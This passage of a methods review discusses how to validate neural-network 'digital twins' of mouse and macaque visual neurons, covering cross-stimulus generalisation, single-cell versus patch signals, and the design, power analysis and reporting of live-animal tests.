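A twin can outperform a recording because correlations from one minute of video vary a lot by chance, while the twin's have little sampling noise but include the model's errors. In these mice, those errors mattered less than the shortage of recorded video. With enough recorded clips, direct measurement would outperform the twin.

Signal correlation is also a weak test of a twin used to generate images. It summarizes thousands of ordinary moments, so a twin can score well and still be wrong about which image excites a neuron most.

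The main finding of the MICrONS study was that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. This held when the researchers used recorded signal correlations instead of predicted ones, and it changed little across neurons with better or worse twins. Similarity computed from the twin also predicted the connections better than the classical recorded measures did. The researchers identified the connections with electron microscopy, which they did not use to fit the twin, so this agreement is hard to explain as an artifact of the model.

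### New stimuli for the same twin

The other two properties involved stimuli quite unlike natural video. To measure receptive fields, Ding, Fahey and colleagues showed mice almost an hour of small bright and dark squares at different positions on a gray screen. They calculated receptive-field centers from the recorded responses and from the twin's predicted responses to the same squares, and the two sets of centers agreed closely. The recorded responses gave a usable receptive field for only 44 percent of the neurons, but the twin produced orderly maps of the visual field even for neurons that responded poorly to the squares.

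Running the original experiment on the twin gave a closer match to the recordings than reading the answer from the twin's internal parameters. Each readout contains a position on the feature map, which could be taken as the center of the receptive field. These positions correlated strongly with the recorded centers but tended to lie closer to the middle of the screen. The researchers suggest that the architecture may favor central positions, or that the classical method may be inaccurate because it assumes the neuron responds linearly.

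To bring the twin's predicted orientation tuning closer to the recorded tuning, the researchers adjusted the parts outside the core on moving oriented noise as well as natural video. Afterward, 95 percent of the tuned neurons had a predicted preference within 19.7 degrees of the recorded one. Random guesses would fall that close only 22 percent of the time, because two orientations can differ by at most 90 degrees.

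This result is accurate, but it doesn't show that a twin trained only on natural video would have done as well. A researcher who wants to use an existing twin for gratings should check whether its training included similar patterns. Ding, Fahey and colleagues are optimistic about new kinds of stimuli but call independent validation "essential" for each one.

### Training one twin on another

Ding, Tran and colleagues wanted to generate varied exciting inputs (VEIs) for the MICrONS neurons. Their method uses still images, but the MICrONS twin predicts responses to video. They therefore ran photographs through the video twin, trained a second network on its predictions, and used the second network to generate the VEIs. The second network could reproduce the video twin's errors and add its own.

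To check this procedure, they recorded responses to both photographs and video in three other mice. For each mouse, they trained one network directly on the recorded responses to photographs and another on the video twin's predictions for the same photographs. The second network's VEIs excited the real neurons 80 percent as strongly as its MEIs did. The figure for the direct method in other mice was 75 percent, so training on the twin's predictions doesn't seem to have made the VEIs less effective relative to the MEIs.

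The 80 percent figure would not detect a flaw that weakened the MEIs and VEIs equally, because both came from the same indirect network and their ratio would stay the same. However, the researchers found that a neuron's MEIs from the two networks resembled each other more than they resembled MEIs for other neurons, which makes a serious failure of this kind less likely.

The two networks agreed less well on how much a neuron's VEIs differ from one another. The researchers measure this with a diversity index, based on the average pixel difference between the images. Across 399 neurons, the indices from the two networks had a correlation of 0.46. If the networks are equally reliable and make independent errors, each index would correlate with the neuron's true value at only about

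$$\sqrt{0.46} = 0.68$$

Shared errors would make the true figure lower. The images from the indirect network therefore worked well in the animal, but the index computed from them was a fairly rough measure of each neuron.

This matters for the researchers' conclusion about the MICrONS mouse. They compared 19 neurons with the 570 neurons that received connections from them, and found that the receiving neurons tended to have more varied VEIs. The average increase in the index was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for unconnected pairs whose fibers ran close together, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). Random errors in the index would usually hide a real difference rather than create one, so the finding may well be right. The live test showed that the VEIs excited neurons, but it provides much weaker support for a difference of 0.02 in their diversity.

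Ding, Tran and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on the recording method. Calcium imaging can mix signals from neighboring cells, which might make a single neuron appear to respond to several patterns. They recorded with electrodes in six mice and fitted twins to 364 neurons from the same layers of V1. The diversity indices resembled those from imaging and didn't depend on how much a neuron's spikes seemed contaminated by other cells. These were different neurons in different animals, so the check supports the overall result but doesn't validate the index of any one neuron.

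### A twin of a patch is not a twin of a neuron

The recording method can also change what a twin describes. In *Large-scale calcium imaging reveals a systematic V4 map for encoding natural scenes*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a camera to record the fluorescence of V4 through a window in the skull. They showed three macaques between 17,000 and 20,000 color photographs each and fitted a twin to every 90-micrometer patch of cortex. The twins reached a noise-corrected correlation of about 0.73.

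They then tested the twins in two of the monkeys. The twins had predicted that different regions of V4 respond most strongly to different things, such as faces, dots or particular textures. For each region, the researchers chose 16 photographs with high predicted responses and recorded the pattern of activity these produced across V4. Predicted and recorded patterns correlated at an average of 0.96 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. Recorded patterns for different regions correlated at an average of only 0.41 and 0.37, so the result can't be explained by all the patterns being similar.

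The same group next recorded individual cells with a two-photon microscope, at ten places in each monkey. They compared the response the camera had recorded from a whole imaged area with the responses of the cells inside it.

| Monkey | Photographs shown | Correlation with the average of the cells | Average correlation with a single cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 537 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | 905 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

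The camera signal summarized the cells well as a group but predicted individual cells poorly. The area's response accounted for only about 6 to 10 percent of the variance in a typical cell's response (the squares of the correlations in the last column). Noise explains part of the drop, since averaging over many cells removes it. But Wang, Lee and colleagues also found that single cells were more selective than the area as a whole, and that neighboring cells differed in their preferences.

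These correlations used recorded camera signals, and a twin that predicts those signals would probably do no better. Even a perfect twin would correlate with a typical cell below the 0.4 cutoff. The live result of 0.96 is therefore not evidence that such a twin can predict a single neuron, even in the same area of the same monkey.

### Images unlike the training images

Wang, Lee and colleagues also tested their twin on altered photographs. For the face region in one monkey, they used 12 photographs and made two more versions of each. One version showed only the part that the twin identified as important, such as a nose or mouth, and the other had that part covered. Across all 36 images, predicted and recorded responses had a correlation of 0.84. The three versions produced very different responses on average, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but the twin's predictions still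 worked for images unlike ordinary photographs.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, tested the same twin, unchanged, on images much less like its training photographs. They used simple outline shapes, flat textures and about 30,000 images of computer-rendered solid objects. They found that patches of cortex preferring outline shapes over textures also tended to prefer solid objects over flat ones. They present these results as predictions for future recordings.

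Some of the twin's predictions don't match earlier recordings of single neurons. The preference for solid over flat objects was roughly normally distributed across neurons in the recordings, but skewed toward flat on the twin. The earlier work also found that more neurons varied their responses across shapes than across textures. Bian and colleagues report the opposite for the twin, although their formula and one of their sentences imply that the twin agrees with the recordings.

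Several explanations are possible. The twin models patches of about 100 neurons, so even a perfect twin could differ from single-neuron recordings. Bian and colleagues also used a somewhat different set of shapes, because the earlier study had not published its exact set. Or the twin may be inaccurate for artificial images. Nobody can distinguish between these explanations without showing the images to a monkey.

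The predicted responses give some reason to suspect inaccuracy. Bian and colleagues measured the preference for solid objects with an index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{R_{\text{solid}} - R_{\text{flat}}}{\max(R_{\text{solid}}, R_{\text{flat}})}$$

where each $R$ is a predicted response. For one example patch, the responses to shaded objects and their flat versions ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, while its preferred photographs reached 0.30 to 0.42. Suppose the twin predicts 0.10 for a solid object and 0.08 for a flat one, giving an index of 0.2. If the first prediction is too high by 0.03, the correct index is about −0.13, and the patch actually prefers the flat object. The same error would hardly matter for a photograph with a response of 0.36.

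The preferences were also unstable on the twin itself. When the researchers added surface texture to the shaded objects, 787 of the 3,048 patches, or 26 percent, switched between preferring solid and preferring flat. Some of these switches may reflect real properties of V4, but a patch whose index is close to zero can switch because of a very small error.

Weak responses also make a twin's accuracy on new images harder to interpret. Let $S$ be the variance of the neuron's true average responses across the new images and $E$ the variance of the twin's errors. If the errors are unrelated to the responses, the noise-corrected correlation is

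$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+E}}$$

With $S$ and $E$ equal, the correlation is 0.71. If the new images produce a quarter of the response variance and the twin's errors, measured in spikes, stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.45 because the twin has smaller differences to predict. A drop in correlation on new images can come from larger errors or from responses that vary less, and reporting the size of the errors alongside the correlation helps to distinguish the two.

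A simpler mismatch comes from preparing images differently. The V4 team prepared images at 7 pixels per degree of visual angle for its main twins, but at 5.8 for the twins in its live test, to save time. A stripe ten pixels wide would measure 1.4 degrees for the main twins and 1.7 for those in the live test. Anyone who borrows a twin can catch such mistakes by first running the original test photographs through it and checking that it reproduces the published scores.

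Groups that have recorded responses to two kinds of image can estimate the loss directly by training a twin on one kind, testing it on the other, and comparing the result with a twin trained on both. The rendered scenes that Franke and colleagues showed in some V4 sessions allow this comparison. Publishing it with any twin would be useful, because later users could see how much accuracy the twin loses on a different kind of image.

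### Questions to ask before borrowing

- Does the twin describe a single neuron? The camera signal from V4 matched the average of many cells at about 0.75 but a typical cell at only 0.25 to 0.32.
- Which parts of the twin come from the neuron's own recordings? The MICrONS twins borrowed a core from eight other mice, but each neuron had its own readout and its own held-out score.
- Did the live test include neurons with scores as low as the lowest in the new study? In the V4 test that Lad and colleagues cite, probably one or two of 55 neurons scored below their cutoff.
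- Did it cover the same brain area, the same use of color and the same direction of response? For Lad and colleagues, the cited test leaves out V1, color and suppression.
- Did anyone validate the quantity the new study will report? VEIs from the indirect network excited neurons about as strongly as predicted, but the diversity index agreed only moderately with the one from the direct network.
- Did the twin's training include this kind of image? Ding, Fahey and colleagues added oriented noise to the training before they relied on their twins for orientation.
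- Are the predicted responses large compared with the twin's likely errors? Many of the solid-object preferences on the V4 twin rest on small differences between weak responses.
- Can recorded data confirm at least part of the result? The link between similar responses and connections in the MICrONS mouse also appeared in the recorded responses, so it doesn't depend on the twin alone.

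## Planning a live test and wording the claim before it

Lad and colleagues call a test in live animals "an essential next step" for their descriptions of V1 and V4 neurons. It can't use the same neurons, because the recordings came from removable probes. A laboratory would have to record new neurons, fit twins to them, write new descriptions and show the resulting images while the probe still picked up the same cells. Willeke and colleagues did this with MEIs in a single day. Working through language adds little to the schedule, because six neurons need only 180 new pictures and captions for 180 photographs (15 exciting and 15 suppressing per neuron).

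### Fixing the plan before the recording

A live test can provide evidence against the descriptions only if the researchers decide in advance what counts as a failure. In a same-day test, they can't choose the images weeks ahead, because the images depend on neurons that nobody has recorded yet. They can still set the prompts, code, number of images and sessions, rule for choosing neurons, success criterion and exclusions beforehand, and deposit the plan in a public registry. On the day, they save the images with a time stamp before showing any of them.

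Ding, Tran and colleagues state that they did not use statistical methods to set their sample sizes and did not work blind to the experimental conditions. Blinding would take little work. One person can give the image files coded names, and whoever matches cells between recordings can finish before anyone looks at the responses to the generated images. This order matters because people often do part of the matching by eye.

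The language study's criterion was a percentile among 1.2 million photographs, far more than an animal could be shown. A live recording can instead use a criterion that compares the neuron's own 15 generated images with 19 other sets of 15, each made for a different neuron. The neuron passes for excitation if its own set evokes the highest average response of the 20 sets. If the descriptions contained nothing specific to the neuron, it would pass 5 percent of the time by chance. For suppression, its own set has to evoke the lowest average response and also push firing below the baseline rate.

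Averaging over all 15 images prevents one lucky image from producing a pass. All 20 sets need the same search over rotations, shifts and sizes on the tested neuron's twin. The 19 other neurons should come from earlier sessions, because neurons along the same probe often prefer similar images, so a correct description could score lower than a neighbor's.

### One day of recording

On a good day, a monkey completes about 1,400 trials of 15 images, or 21,000 showings. This is enough for six neurons:

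| Images | Number | Showings of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 7,500 | 1 | 7,500 |
| Test photographs, before the twins are fitted | 75 | 20 | 1,500 |
| The same test photographs, afterward | 75 | 20 | 1,500 |
| Image sets for the six neurons | 3,960 | 2 | 7,920 |
| Contrast-matched random photographs | 125 | 20 | 2,500 |

Each neuron has 44 sets of 15 images. Twenty-one are for excitation: the neuron's own set, the 19 sets made for other neurons, and one set made from its own suppressing description. Another 21 are for suppression, with the roles reversed. The last two sets are the photographs that activate the neuron most and least. Gondur and colleagues released ImageBeagle, a tool that searches millions of photographs fast enough to find these two sets during an experiment.

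Two showings per image are enough because the criterion uses the average across the set. Ding, Tran and colleagues showed one VEI 20 times and 20 different VEIs once each, and both gave the same average activation. Showing more images with fewer repeats also tests more of what the description covers.

The researchers should shuffle all the images in the second half of the day, so that slow changes in firing affect every set equally. They should also divide the session into two blocks, each containing every generated image once. If the monkey stops early, each set loses some repeats, but none is missing.

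Showing the test photographs a second time checks the twin. If it predicts these responses as well as the earlier ones, the neuron is probably the same and its preferences have not changed. If the predictions are still in the right order but uniformly too high, the researchers can rescale them using the photographs alone. If the correlation between predicted and recorded responses has dropped sharply, the neuron can't provide evidence for or against its description. The researchers should decide in advance how large a drop excludes a neuron.

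### What each control excludes

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The neuron's most activating photographs | The description or the image generator lost something that the photographs contained |
| Images made for other neurons | Vivid, clean generated pictures excite most neurons, whatever they show |
| Contrast-matched random photographs | The generated images work because of their contrast or size |
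| Images from the opposite description | The images contain features the neuron responds to, but the description has the direction wrong |

The photographs in the first row and the images from the opposite description need the same search and contrast as the generated images. If the researchers rotate the exciting pictures to raise the predicted response and the suppressing pictures to lower it, the search alone could produce a difference between the two sets. They should therefore also show the suppressing pictures rotated to raise the predicted response.

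The random photographs measure the neuron's ordinary range, so they don't need the search.

### A baseline that leaves room for suppression

With 15 images shown twice and spikes counted for 100 milliseconds each time, the researchers observe a neuron for three seconds per set. If the neuron fires at random and its baseline is known precisely, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of detecting that a set has halved its firing rate, at a significance level of 5 percent:

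| Baseline (spikes per second) | Expected spikes in three seconds | Chance of detecting a halved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 20% |
| 5 | 15 | 66% |
| 10 | 30 | 92% |

If a neuron normally fires at 0.5 spikes per second, even complete silence would not be significant, because it would occur by chance 22 percent of the time. A minimum of 5 spikes per second is therefore reasonable for this design. Neurons that fire below this rate should be counted as untestable for suppression, not as failures.

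Measuring the baseline takes no extra time because each trial already begins with 300 milliseconds of gray screen. The last 100 milliseconds of each gray period add up to 70 seconds over 700 trials. For a neuron firing 5 spikes per second, that gives a standard error of about 0.3 spikes per second.

But requiring a neuron to fire below its gray-screen rate may be a demanding test of suppression. Gondur and colleagues suggest that V4 neurons raise their baseline firing when a new image appears, and that the image's content then pushes firing above or below that baseline. An image could therefore suppress a neuron relative to the raised baseline without bringing it below its gray-screen rate. Also reporting the median response to the random photographs would show how many neurons respond this way.

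### Testing the cutoff itself

Live tests have mostly used neurons with good twins, so they provide little information about neurons below a cutoff. To test a cutoff of 0.4, researchers could randomly draw two neurons per session from each of three score ranges: 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.55, and above 0.55.

With neurons from the whole range, a logistic regression can estimate how the chance of success, $p$, depends on correlation to average, $\rho$:

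$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\rho$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = -2$ and $b = 8$. The chance of success is then 60 percent at a score of 0.3, 77 percent at 0.4 and 88 percent at 0.5. A laboratory that wants every included neuron to have at least an 80 percent chance would set its cutoff at 0.42. Errors in the measured scores flatten the fitted curve, so the true relationship is probably somewhat steeper.

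Noise in the live recording can make one neuron pass less often than another even when their own images work equally well. Suppose each neuron's own images evoke responses two standard deviations above the average for the 19 other sets, and those sets differ from one another by half a standard deviation. (The unit is the standard deviation of the neuron's true average responses to photographs.) A neuron with an explainable variance of 0.33 would then pass about 99 percent of the time, but one with 0.05 would pass only about 62 percent. Unreliable neurons also tend to have low correlations to average, so success would appear to depend on the twin's accuracy even if it depended only on noise.

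A simulation can separate failures caused by noise from failures caused by a bad twin. The researchers take the twin's predictions for all 20 sets, add noise resampled from the neuron's recorded repeats, and count how often the neuron would pass if the twin were right. A band of neurons that passes the live test 60 percent of the time has performed as predicted if the simulation gives 62 percent, but has bad twins if the simulation gives 95 percent.

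The rule for matching cells can also remove the neurons most important to this test. About half of the neurons with an explainable variance of 0.05 would miss the V4 team's required correlation of 0.5 between recordings, even if nothing had changed. A fairer rule would set the threshold according to each neuron's reliability. The researchers should also report the success rate with and without the neurons that fall below the threshold.

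### How many neurons

Suppose 16 of the 20 neurons in one accuracy band pass. The success rate is 80 percent, and Wilson's formula gives its 95 percent interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from 58 to 92 percent. If 12 of 20 neurons pass in a lower band, its interval runs from 39 to 78 percent. The intervals overlap widely, and the result would not show that the bands differ. Even if the true rates were 80 and 60 percent, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 30 percent of the time.

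The number of neurons needed in each band, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the 5 percent level, is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| True success rates | Neurons needed per band |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 |

Distinguishing 80 percent from 60 percent therefore takes 158 neurons across the two bands. The V4 test yielded 55 usable neurons in 24 sessions, or 2.3 per session, so 158 would take about 69 sessions. That is many sessions, but the same team recorded 100 for its main dataset. Imaging is much faster. Ding, Tran and colleagues tested 500 neurons in eight mice, about 62 per mouse, so three mice could supply enough.

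These formulas treat every neuron as independent, but neurons from one animal share its alertness, its eye movements and any mistake in setting up the screen. If the outcomes of two neurons from the same animal have a correlation of $c$, then $n$ neurons are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

independent ones when estimating a success rate that should hold for other animals. With $c = 0.05$, 62 neurons from one mouse are worth about 15. Comparing bands within each animal avoids most of this loss, because whatever the neurons share affects both bands. This is another reason to draw from every band in every session.

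### Reading the outcome

**The order is right but the firing rates are wrong.** Running the straight-line check of the twin's scale separately on the test photographs and the generated images helps locate the error. If both slopes are about 0.7, the neuron's overall firing has probably dropped since the twin was trained. If the slope is 1 for photographs and 0.6 for generated images, the twin overestimates the neuron's response to generated images in particular. In both cases, the researchers may still be able to claim that the generated images excite the neuron more than others do, but they can't make a claim about the number of spikes.

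This outcome is quite likely. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used models to alter natural images to push a population of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex toward a chosen pattern of activity. The activity moved strongly in the intended direction, but less than the models predicted.

If the generated images excite the neuron as predicted but fail to suppress it, the least activating photographs can help locate the problem. If those photographs do suppress the neuron, the twin's suppressing features are real but were lost in the description or the image generation. If the photographs don't suppress it either, the twin is probably wrong about weak responses. When excitation fails, the same comparison can be made with the most activating photographs.

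**If only neurons near the cutoff fail** and the simulation shows that noise doesn't explain the failures, the cutoff is too low. The researchers should raise it and recalculate earlier in-silico results for the neurons that remain. They should then confirm the higher cutoff on new neurons, because a cutoff chosen to fit one set of results will look better on those results than on others.

**Neurons fail at every level of accuracy.** The first thing to rule out is an error in the experiment. Showing images at the wrong size or position would make every neuron fail, and so would a wrong match between the two recordings. Ding, Tran and colleagues used a bracket to keep the monitor in the same position each day. If the twins still predict responses to the test photographs well and the most activating photographs work, the setup is fine and the descriptions have failed. If the generated images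 excite the neurons strongly but no more than images made for other neurons do, the descriptions are too general.

### Keeping hold of the neurons

With a removable probe, researchers only have to match neurons between the two halves of one day. The V4 team did this by joining the recordings and sorting them as one. *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes* describes this as an established method that can work well for pairs of recordings, but says existing methods can't handle the amount of data from a long series of sessions.

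Implanted probes can record from the same neurons again, but many neurons can't be matched from one recording to the next. In *An adaptable, reusable, and light implant for chronic Neuropixels probes*, software matched only 50 percent of neurons between two recordings made on the same day in mice, and the share fell as the interval grew. Some neurons remained identifiable for months. The timing between their successive spikes stayed stable, which is good evidence that the matches were correct because the software had not used that timing to make them.

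Repeated sessions can also lead to double counting. *Density-based longitudinal neuron tracking in high-density electrophysiological recordings* warns that an implanted probe can pick up the same neuron on several days. A neuron that passes in three sessions still counts as only one neuron in the success rate.

Implants can also deteriorate before the experiment is finished. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), researchers planned to stimulate sites chosen by a model in two monkeys and measure how this changed the animals' choices, but they could run the experiment in only one because signal quality in the other had declined. A laboratory with an aging implant should run the live test before experiments that can wait.

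In mouse imaging experiments, the twins can be trained overnight. Ding, Tran and colleagues accepted a cell recorded the next day as a match for a chosen neuron if the two lay less than 10 micrometers apart, their average responses to 100 repeated photographs correlated at 0.42 or higher, and the pair looked right to a person. They chose 0.42 because only 1 percent of mismatched pairs reached it. On average, 56 percent of the chosen neurons met all three conditions, so ending up with 158 usable neurons would require choosing about 280.

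### When the neurons are gone

The best substitute is to repeat the whole procedure in new animals, with new twins and new descriptions. This tests the method. A good result makes the earlier descriptions more credible as a group, but it can't confirm any one of them.

An easier option is to show existing images to new animals. Karantzas and colleagues have deposited their MEIs and LEIs, along with lists of each neuron's most and least activating images, so any laboratory that can record from macaque V4 could do this. The new neurons have no counterparts among the old ones, so the predictions must be about the population. For example, the old twins predict which pairs of images evoke similar patterns of activity across V4 neurons. Researchers can calculate the same similarities from the new recordings and correlate them with the predictions.

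Even perfect twins would not reach a correlation of 1 here, because each animal contributes a different sample of neurons. The correlation between two new animals provides a benchmark. If their similarities correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.55 between the old twins and a new animal is close to the best one could expect. The result also applies mainly to populations of the size recorded. The inferotemporal study notes this limit on its own findings, since the area contains roughly 10 million neurons.

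### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The images drive the twin | Higher predicted responses than control images that had the same number of attempts |
| The images drive a second model of the neuron | Strong predicted responses from a separately trained evaluator, preferably with a different architecture |
| The method usually works for neurons like these | A live test on other neurons from the same area, with similar scores and the same kind of image |
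| The images drive the neuron | Higher recorded responses than to contrast-matched random photographs |
| The description is specific to the neuron | Higher recorded responses than to images made for other neurons, after the same search |
| The images suppress the neuron | Firing below a measured baseline, and lower than for other neurons' suppressing images |
| The images drive the neuron more than its best natural images | Higher recorded responses than to the top photographs from a large, named collection, after the same search |

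Until someone runs a live test, the wording should present the responses as predictions. Lad and colleagues write in their abstract that their images "drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th" percentile in V4. They mention that the verification was in silico, but "drove" suggests a recording. A caption in the same paper refers to agreement between "predicted and observed activity", although nobody observed a neuron's response to the generated images.

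A more exact version would be "Of the 394 V4 neurons recorded, 205 passed the accuracy cutoff, and for 197 of those, the best of 15 generated images had a predicted response above the 95th percentile for ImageNet photographs." This is longer, but the reader learns how many neurons the result covers, how many images were generated for each, and that the responses came from a model.

### Reporting checklist

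For any study that tests generated images on twins:

- The number of neurons left after each step, starting with spike sorting.
- Each neuron's correlation to average, explainable variance and baseline rate, with the number of test images and repeats.
- Which model selected the images, which model scored them, and what data and pretrained parts they share.
- The number of images generated per neuron and the number of rotated, shifted or resized versions tried, for the controls as well.
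- The median result for the whole set of images next to the best one.
- The prompts, the code, the images and the result for every neuron, including the failures.

For a live test, also:

- The date of the registered plan and every departure from it.
- The rule for matching neurons between recordings and the number lost to each part of it.
- The twin's accuracy on photographs on the day of the test.
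- Success rates with intervals for each accuracy band and each animal, including neurons below the cutoff.
- The success rate expected from noise alone if the twins were right.
- The number of neurons whose baseline was too low to test for suppression.
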